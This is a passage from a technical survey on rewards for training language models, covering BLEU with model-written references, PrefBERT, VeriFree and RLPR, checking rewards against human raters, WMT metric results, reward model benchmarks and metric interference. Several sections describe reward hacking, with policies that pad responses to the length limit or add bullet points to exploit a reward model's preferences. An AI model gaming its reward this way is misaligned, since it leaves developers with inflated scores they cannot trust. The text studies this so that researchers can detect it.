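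He et al. class self-verification as an external reward and argue that such rewards stay reliable however good the policy becomes. That is true of a calculator or a proof checker, but here the checker was a language model whose verdicts could be wrong and whose accuracy changed during training. Countdown is also an unusually favourable test because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Checking whether a summary leaves out an important point may be nearly as hard as writing a good summary.

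The wording of the checking prompt mattered too. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy and rose above 80% with either of two prompts. The base model improved only with the longer prompt, which told it not to look for a new solution and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. The researchers could tell which prompt worked because they had the scoring program.

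## BLEU with references written by models

Reference-based metrics lost favour partly because people had to write the references, but language models can now write them cheaply. For *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid $237 to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer 50,000 prompts, about half a cent each. They argue that with good references, BLEU can replace the reward model when training a chat assistant.

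### Agreement with users' votes

They first tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Nine other language models wrote references for the same questions. A phrase in a response counts as a match if it occurs in any of the references. The response with the higher BLEU score was treated as BLEU's choice.

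| How the better response was chosen | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, references by five models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

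The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but the results section gives 77.6%. The lower figure is probably an error, since it would mean the larger model scored lower than the smaller one.

BLEU beat the length rule by 9.1 points and the larger reward model beat it by 12.5, so BLEU had nearly three quarters of the reward model's advantage. Averaging their standardised scores agreed with users more often than either did alone, so the two also seem to make different mistakes. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference had a heading for each language and gave the figure as 6.1 billion. The response that matched both the headings and the figure scored 0.18 on BLEU and the other scored 0.10, so in this case matching words tracked the format and the facts.

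However, this test is easier than ranking rollouts from a single policy. The two responses in an Arena pair usually come from different chatbots, and the better chatbot may simply write more like Claude. ROUGE did little better than chance when Stiennon and colleagues compared Reddit summaries from the same policy, although Reddit users, not strong models, wrote those references.

### Long references and mathematics

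Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models to write references, but BLEU agreed with users less often when it used Gemini's references. These were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference writers, agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched phrases in longer texts obscure the useful differences.

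BLEU's brevity penalty is another possible explanation. Suppose two responses have 100 and 120 words. With a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.72, which favors the longer response by a factor of 1.3. With a 450-word reference, the multipliers are 0.03 and 0.06, which favors the longer response by a factor of 2.1, so the comparison depends mostly on length.

BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning in a larger set of 18,219 Arena pairs. This is unsurprising, since two equivalent answers may have no words in common. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a method that depends less on exact wording. A language model picks out content and style elements from the reference, and simple rules then check each rollout for them.

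### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the public Tulu 3 collection. They kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's output had the lowest BLEU score. The main runs used the references that came with the collection. People had written 45.2% of the references in the 50,000-prompt pool, so the main result is not a test of purely model-written references.

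The researchers trained three models using GRPO, with either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. They also trained models to imitate the references, first for one pass through the data and then for 1,250 updates, as many as in the GRPO runs. GPT-4.1 mini graded their answers on four benchmarks of user questions. The table gives the averages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
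|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

(The Llama model had already imitated the full set of 50,000 references before any of these runs.)

On Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU produced 89% of the improvement that training with the reward model did. The gap came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which the reward model scored 76.8 and BLEU scored 70.8. The two scored about the same on the other three benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-3B, BLEU produced only 61% of the improvement and scored lower on all four benchmarks. On Llama, BLEU scored slightly higher than the reward model, but neither did as well as one pass of imitation.

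The longer imitation runs weaken the case for BLEU as a reward, because they beat it on both Qwen models with the same references and no reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues caution that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, but much of the benefit evidently came from the references and did not require BLEU.

The choice of prompts mattered greatly. In smaller runs on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, and training on random ones gave 40.7. Training on the easiest gave 33.4, below the untrained model's 34.3, although the paper describes an improvement in every case. Finding the hardest prompts also requires a reference for every prompt in the pool, including those never used in training.

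The researchers also compared reference writers on the 1,000 hardest prompts:

| Source of references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (people and models) | 45.3 |
| Tulu 3 and four models together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| No references (reward model) | 44.1 |

References written entirely by models worked, but none did as well as the partly human set, and Gemini's were almost useless. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while training cut rollouts off at 512, so the policy could not have matched their length. Agreement with Arena users correlated only weakly with training results, at 0.34 across the five single-model sets.

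### Human preferences and factual claims

Because a language model had graded the benchmarks, Chang and colleagues also asked two people to compare 120 pairs of responses from the 7-billion-parameter models. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with the reward model in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the response from the model trained with the reward model in the remaining 47.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so two equally good models would score above 50% if there were any ties. Both annotators were co-authors, though neither had seen any outputs beforehand. The result rules out a collapse in quality like the one Paulus and colleagues saw with ROUGE, but it is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

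The factuality results favour BLEU more clearly. VeriScore, an automatic checker, splits a response into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. Its score combines the number of supported claims with their share of all claims.

| Questions | Imitation, one pass | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

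The BLEU-trained model had a larger share of supported claims on all three sets, including 63.9% against 56.0% on FreshQA. But it still invented facts. When asked about the oldest living person, it named Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong date of birth, and said that Tanaka was still alive in October 2023. The checker rejected the claim that Tanaka was alive but wrongly accepted the claim that Tanaka was the world's oldest living person.

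### What the references replace

Using BLEU as the reward removes the need for a reward model, and computing it can be up to 48 times faster. The reward still depends on a judgement about what makes a good response. Whoever writes each prompt's reference makes that judgement in advance by choosing the facts, format and length. When the writer is a model such as Claude or GPT-4o, the judgement also reflects the human feedback that shaped that model.

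BLEU gives a rollout that improves on the reference a lower score than a copy of the reference. RIVAL has the same limit. A developer whose policy is already as good as the available reference writers therefore has little to gain from using BLEU as a reward.

### PrefBERT

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference but replaces word counting with a learned comparison. Its scorer, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 rated examples. It takes a reference and a response together as input and predicts a rating from 1 to 5, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The input doesn't include the prompt, so only the reference indicates what the user asked for.

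*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives the example of a prompt for 66 words in support of a petition to save *The Exorcist*.

| Score | 688-word reply | 58-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reward model without a reference | 0.37 | 0.22 |
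| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

BERTScore, which compares word vectors, and the reward model both rank the replies in the wrong order. ROUGE-L ranks them correctly, although Liang and colleagues say it fails to distinguish them. In a GRPO group of only these two replies, ROUGE-L and PrefBERT would give identical advantages, because GRPO standardises the difference. With more rollouts, a difference as small as 0.02 could easily be noise.

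Li and colleagues then used each score to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions from Reddit, general instructions, and prompts built around web documents. GPT-4 rated the responses, and four of the paper's authors rated a sample covering 150 prompts.

| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
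| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model without a reference | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

The policy trained with the reward model learned to write long responses, which reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60. GPT-4 rated them as highly as PrefBERT's, but the human raters disliked them. The table gives PrefBERT an average human rating of 3.36, but the correct figure may be higher, since the paper reports 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three datasets.

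Training on ROUGE-L lowered the model's ratings from GPT-4, whereas training on BLEU had improved the models in *BLEUBERI*. The references probably explain much of the difference. Many of Li and colleagues' references were casual Reddit answers or the output of an older OpenAI model, and their policy had already learned to follow instructions. Training it to imitate these references lowered its rating by a full point, so greater overlap with them was a poor goal. In *BLEUBERI*, imitating the references helped. A short imitation run may therefore be a quick way to test whether a set of references is good enough to reward overlap with it.

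### The probability of the reference

For questions with short answers, a policy's own probabilities can take the place of a metric. In VeriFree, introduced by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$. A program then appends the reference answer $y^*$ and rewards the reasoning by the probability that the policy gives to that answer. If only one string is correct, this equals the average reward from sampling answers $y$ and checking each for an exact match:

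$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\big]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

Suppose the policy would give the right answer 30% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning. An exact-match check returns 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's training signal is less noisy.

The equality fails when an answer can be written in several ways. If the reference is "8/5" and the policy gives "8/5" a probability of 0.2 and "1.6" a probability of 0.7, the reward is 0.2 although the policy is right 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that adding equivalent answers helped slightly. They also limited training to references of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate model that checked answers against the reference reached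 65.9%. With the smallest policy, the two methods performed equally well.

Longer references are a problem because the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected token can make it very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, lowering the first to 0.01 divides the product by five but reduces the average only from 0.55 to 0.54. Using the product instead of the average in RLPR cut accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

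RLPR also subtracts $r_0$, the average probability of the reference's tokens when the policy answers without reasoning:

$$\hat r=\text{clip}\Big(\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}p_t-r_0,\;0,\;1\Big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the reference's token $t$ after reasoning, and clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1. As with the similar term in RLP, $r_0$ cancels out of the advantages, except where clipping sets the reward to zero for any reasoning that makes the reference less likely.

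To check the reward, Yu and colleagues had people mark responses to 100 questions as right or wrong. They measured how often each score ranked a right response above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. On general questions, a rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a trained checking model 0.69, and the average probability beat the trained model by at least 20%. Training with the average probability raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. Training with the checking model gave 52.0%, and VeriFree, which Yu and colleagues reran on the same model, gave 49.4%.

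Neither method needs a separate model to check answers, but both need a reference for every training question. They score only how well the reasoning leads to the reference, not the answer the policy writes. That suits exam questions, but it would not show whether a summary was readable or a letter had the right tone.

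## Checking a reward against human judgement before training

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, and a bad reward can leave the policy worse than before, so developers usually first test a reward on outputs that people have judged. As Ito and colleagues summarise the reasoning, a metric must be reliable if it correlates strongly with human judgements. But a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of output, and recent experiments suggest that agreement with human judgements before training only roughly predicts how useful a reward will be.

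### The standard test

The test usually has five steps:

1. Developers collect several outputs for each input, ideally from the policy they plan to train.
2. People rate each output or choose the better of two. More than one person judges at least some of the outputs.
3. The developers check how well the raters agree, then combine their judgements into an average or a majority vote.
4. A program computes the reward for the same outputs.
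5. The developers measure the agreement between the reward and the raters for each input, then average over inputs.

*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) describes using this test to choose among several automatic judges of data visualisations. Four annotators with experience in the field compared outputs in pairs, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. They measured agreement among the annotators using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all annotators give the same ranking and near 0 if their rankings show no overall agreement. They picked the judge with the highest sum of Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman correlation.

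### Raters and their disagreements

The result depends on who the raters are and what they can see. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) makes this point about translation, where it also matters how much of the surrounding text raters see. In summarization, the crowd workers who rated Böhm and colleagues' summaries had not seen the articles.

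Disagreement among raters also limits how well a reward can appear to do. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Because people choosing at random would agree on half of the pairs, researchers often report $\kappa$, which corrects for chance:

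$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e=0.5$, the experts' $\kappa$ is 0.428, ranging from 0.348 for reports on the arts to 0.503 for those on law and regulation.

The paper calls 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for a model trained on these labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. Whether 71.4% is really a bound depends on why the experts disagreed. Two extreme cases would both produce that figure:

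- Many pairs have no better report. The experts all agree on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. The best possible reward matches them on the 43% and on half of the rest, which comes to 71.4%.
- Every pair has a better report, but experts make mistakes. Each one independently finds the better report 83% of the time. A perfect reward then agrees with a single expert 83% of the time, and with the majority of three 92% of the time.

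In both cases, we would expect all three experts to agree on about 57% of the pairs. They actually agreed on 57.8%, so we can't tell from these votes which explanation is right. Five votes per pair could help, since all five experts would agree on 46% of the pairs in the first case and 39% in the second.

A reward can agree with a panel better than the panel's members agree with one another. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports an automatic judge for image evaluation that had a $\kappa$ of 0.729 with the majority of four annotators, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.531 (on a version of $\kappa$ that gives partial credit for near misses). *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic design, puts an average rater's accuracy at 74.1% and treats accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. That suspicion is reasonable only if the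 raters disagreed mostly because of taste rather than mistakes.

Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and model judges agreed much less with people on responses of similar quality, and on responses that people themselves disagreed about. Rollouts from one policy are often similar in quality, so a test that mixes strong and weak systems may overstate how well a reward agrees with people on those rollouts.

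### An example with five outputs

A reward's correlation with human judgement can be misleading even when it is measured perfectly. Suppose people rank five outputs from V (best) to Z (worst), and two rewards rank them differently.

| Output | People | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.9 | 0 |
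| Pairs in the right order | | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Picks the best output | | No | Yes |

For $n$ outputs without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an output's two ranks. Reward A swaps only the top two, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$. Reward B reverses the lower four. Its squared differences add up to 20, and $\rho=1-120/120=0$.

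For best-of-N selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring output, reward B is the better choice despite its correlation of zero. GRPO uses every score in the group, so the better choice depends on how long training runs. Suppose each reward gives 5 points to its top-ranked output, 4 to the next, and so on. Reward B gives V an advantage of +1.41, but it also gives Z, the worst output, +0.71. If the five outputs are equally likely and evenly spaced in quality, the first small update improves average quality with reward A and leaves it unchanged with reward B. But if training continues for long enough without a KL penalty, reward A leads the policy to W and reward B leads it to V. A developer who reports only the correlation would miss this difference between short and long training.

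### How researchers validate translation metrics

The largest regular test of this kind is the metrics task at WMT, the annual translation conference. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic scores on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each pair. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). They used MQM, the error-counting scheme, for the other two.

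The task measures two kinds of agreement between metrics and human ratings. *Soft pairwise accuracy* compares whole systems and is high when a metric and the human ratings give similar statistical confidence that one system is better than another. The other measure compares translations of the same source text and gives the share of pairs that a metric correctly ranks or correctly treats as tied. This is more relevant to GRPO. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

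| Score | Uses a reference | Comparing systems | Comparing translations of one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3 with a detailed prompt) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, prompted as a judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of word vectors) | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
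| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free version | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMET-Kiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control that sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control that sees only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models did best at comparing systems, but simple reference-based metrics did best at comparing translations of the same text. The simple metrics' success was surprising because metrics fitted to human ratings had done well for several years. Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages may explain it, but they have not established the cause. The COMET-Kiwi result is especially worrying for reward training because the metric did slightly worse than a control that doesn't use the source text and so can't measure whether a translation is accurate.

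The metric in the last row uses only the source, so it gives every translation of a source the same score and is right only when people also scored two translations equally. Its score implies that about 19% of pairs were tied, so guessing the order of every pair at random would score about 0.40. The best metric scored 0.558, which is not far above that. Claude 4 scored below 0.40, probably because it often gave several translations the same grade. Identical grades would be useless in GRPO.

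High average agreement can also hide serious failures. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, or standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could detect translations that an annotator had scored below 10, using F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases. For English–Serbian, a second annotator reached 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4, 55% for COMET-Kiwi and 17% for chrF. A policy trained on a reward with this weakness could learn to write in the wrong language, as happened with MetricX in the WALAR experiments. For English–Russian, the second annotator reached only 13%, so the ratings for that pair were a poor guide to which translations had failed.

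### Outputs that nobody rated

The human ratings used to check a reward cover outputs from existing systems. Training then moves the policy towards outputs that the reward scores highly, some of which may be unlike any that the raters saw. Good agreement with the raters on the old outputs is therefore only weak evidence that the reward will score the new ones correctly.

The WMT results show signs of this problem, because some competing translation systems had been tuned on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with human judgement in comparing systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed. The reference-free version of MetricX-25 rose from 0.681 to 0.747. Tuning may not explain the whole increase, because the control that sees only the translation also rose, from 0.572 to 0.684,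 and developers had little reason to tune systems on it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) similarly warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and leaves the official ranking to human evaluation.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly by training five reward models to guide Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The reward models differed in the share of their training comparisons that came from Pythia's own outputs rather than from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of responses by other models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" preferences in place of people.

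| Comparisons from the policy's own outputs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

A developer who tested these models only on UltraFeedback would choose the last one, which was the worst at judging outputs from the policy it was meant to train. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Testing on the policy's own outputs is better, but it covers only the policy before training. RIVAL's first reward model was almost perfect on the original policy's translations but still failed during training.

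### Benchmarks for reward models

Most developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of responses with known preferences. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether this accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be. To find out, researchers have to train policies with several reward models and compare the results.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes both to test reward models before training and to judge the language models trained with them. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs and used DPO to train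 a separate copy of Llama on each set. Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written them.

The trained models' Arena ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine were slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of responses predicted these ratings best, and the paper gives an overall correlation of 0.77. Its ability to rank 20 chatbots barely predicted them, which supports the earlier argument that a reward needs to agree with human judgement on individual outputs. Scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings.

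The figure of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of possible predictors, so the top one may have done best partly by chance. DPO trained on responses that the original model had already written, so the experiment did not test how the reward models would score new outputs as the policy changed.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined that case with PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tasks when the reward model chose the best of 16 responses. This is reassuring but not surprising, because choosing the best of 16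 is much like choosing the best of four.

The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. The researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint across various settings, so a reward model that soon led to over-optimisation could have looked as good as one that stayed reliable.

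The match between reward model and policy mattered more. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the policy did, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model.

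Two reward models can also reach the same accuracy for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, even as the reward rose. RRM-32B more often chose the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can exploit such a preference by adding bullet points to everything. However, Qwen3-14B may also have done better because it belongs to the same model family as the policy, given what Malik and colleagues found.

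### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy records only which output scores higher, but the size of the gap matters too. Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of the rewards that a policy's outputs receive for one input. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random outputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

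Suppose one reward gives four equally likely outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. Both rank the outputs the same way, so they are equally accurate, but the first has a variance of 0.05 and the second 0.0005. When rewards barely differ, the gradient is small and the policy changes slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the reward variance averaged over the training inputs. A hundredfold drop in variance multiplies this minimum by about 4.6.

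A sixth reward model, added to test this, ranked outputs exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between the rewards. Its accuracy was 100% and its variance only 0.111, and it improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

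These results only partly separate accuracy from variance. Among the five ordinary reward models, those that were more accurate on the policy's outputs also had higher variance, so the evidence that accuracy is not enough comes largely from the artificial sixth model. High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment, with public reward models, training on the model with the highest variance increased that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies.

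GRPO's standardisation may reduce the problem of low variance, but it also magnifies noise, so a reward with small gaps between scores still has to be very precise.

Some mistakes in a reward can help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that often writes a mediocre output and rarely writes an excellent one. If the true rewards are 0.8 and 1, training first concentrates the policy on the mediocre output. Progress then nearly stops because almost every rollout is the same. If the reward wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, the policy reaches the excellent output sooner. The researchers saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same response. The model sometimes learned only the easier instruction when each earned half credit, but could learn both when the reward required both.

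Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version ignores a mistake if the worse output still scores below the policy's average reward, since training would make that output less likely. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a similarly weak rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results. Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward, so their experiment does not show how well either measure would predict people's ratings of the trained policies.

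## Checking the trained generator

Tests before training are only a rough guide, so developers also have to test the trained generator. A higher reward isn't evidence that the generator improved. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the average reward usually rises whether or not it measures anything useful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one study, unit tests that passed some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20.

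Blind human comparisons and measures not used in training can show whether the outputs improved. The improvement may not be due to the specific reward, however, because training might have helped with any reward. To test this, developers need a control run that repeats the training with an uninformative reward, such as random numbers.

### Blind comparison

In a blind comparison, people judge pairs of outputs without being told which system wrote each one, but the wording may still reveal the system. When Chang and colleagues compared their BLEU-trained model with one trained on a reward model, the BLEU-trained model began 27.1% of its responses with "Certainly!" and the other began 35.2% with "Sure!". Annotators could have learned to tell the models apart by these openers, so the researchers removed them, and their result therefore applies to slightly edited responses.

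The references don't explain the generator's habit of writing "Certainly!", since fewer than 1% of them contain the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from pretraining.

The test was also small. With 120 pairs and no ties, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, and reducing it to two points would take about 2,400 pairs. In the 63 pairs where both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was only $\kappa = 0.34$.

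### Metric interference

Human comparisons are slow, so developers often test with a second metric instead. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that this can also mislead. They define *metric interference* as using the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. Interference is direct if developers use the metric to choose among finished outputs, and indirect if the metric affects the model's weights, for example by filtering the training data or serving as a reward. They tested choosing among outputs and filtering training data, but not reinforcement learning.

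For the direct case, the translation model Tower-v2-7B generated 20 candidates for each sentence. A program then scored each candidate using the others as references and kept the one with the highest average score. This method is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The table shows the results for English–Chinese.

| Selection method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
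| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

COMET and BLEURT each gave the highest scores to the outputs selected using that same metric. Earlier research suggests that when two systems differ by more than one COMET point, people prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time, but here chrF and BLEU fell by about four points.

In the other three translation directions, selecting by either COMET or BLEURT also raised the other, while chrF and BLEU fell again. A developer who selected with COMET and tested with BLEURT would have reported an improvement. That improvement might have been real, but the two metrics learned from similar data and may share mistakes. Their correlation on translations of the same sentence is 0.75. A lower correlation would not by itself make a metric a safe choice, because safety depends on whether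 the two metrics make the same mistakes. COMET's correlation with chrF is 0.67, not much lower, yet chrF fell when COMET rose.

Filtering training data usually did less harm. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on the 80,000 examples, out of 10 million, that scored highest on a metric. On most metrics, this model did better than one trained on random examples. An exception was English–German data selected with the reference-free version of xCOMET. The score on that metric rose from 61.2 to 63.0, but BLEU fell from 21.0 to 16.2 and COMET from 69.3 to 65.5.

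Interference also makes metrics agree less with human judgments. In the 2024 WMT competition, a version of Tower that selected its outputs with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well metrics ranked this system against others. COMET scored 0.828 against all opponents but 0.678 against the strongest ones. Part of that drop is unrelated to interference, since similar systems are harder to rank. Switching to another metric didn't help. Against the strongest opponents, COMET-Kiwi and xCOMET each scored 0.648 and MetricX scored 0.652.

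Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, predicts what COMET would have said without interference:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET for selection.
2. Fit a model that predicts each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics.
3. Apply that model to the system under test, and use the predicted score in place of the real one.

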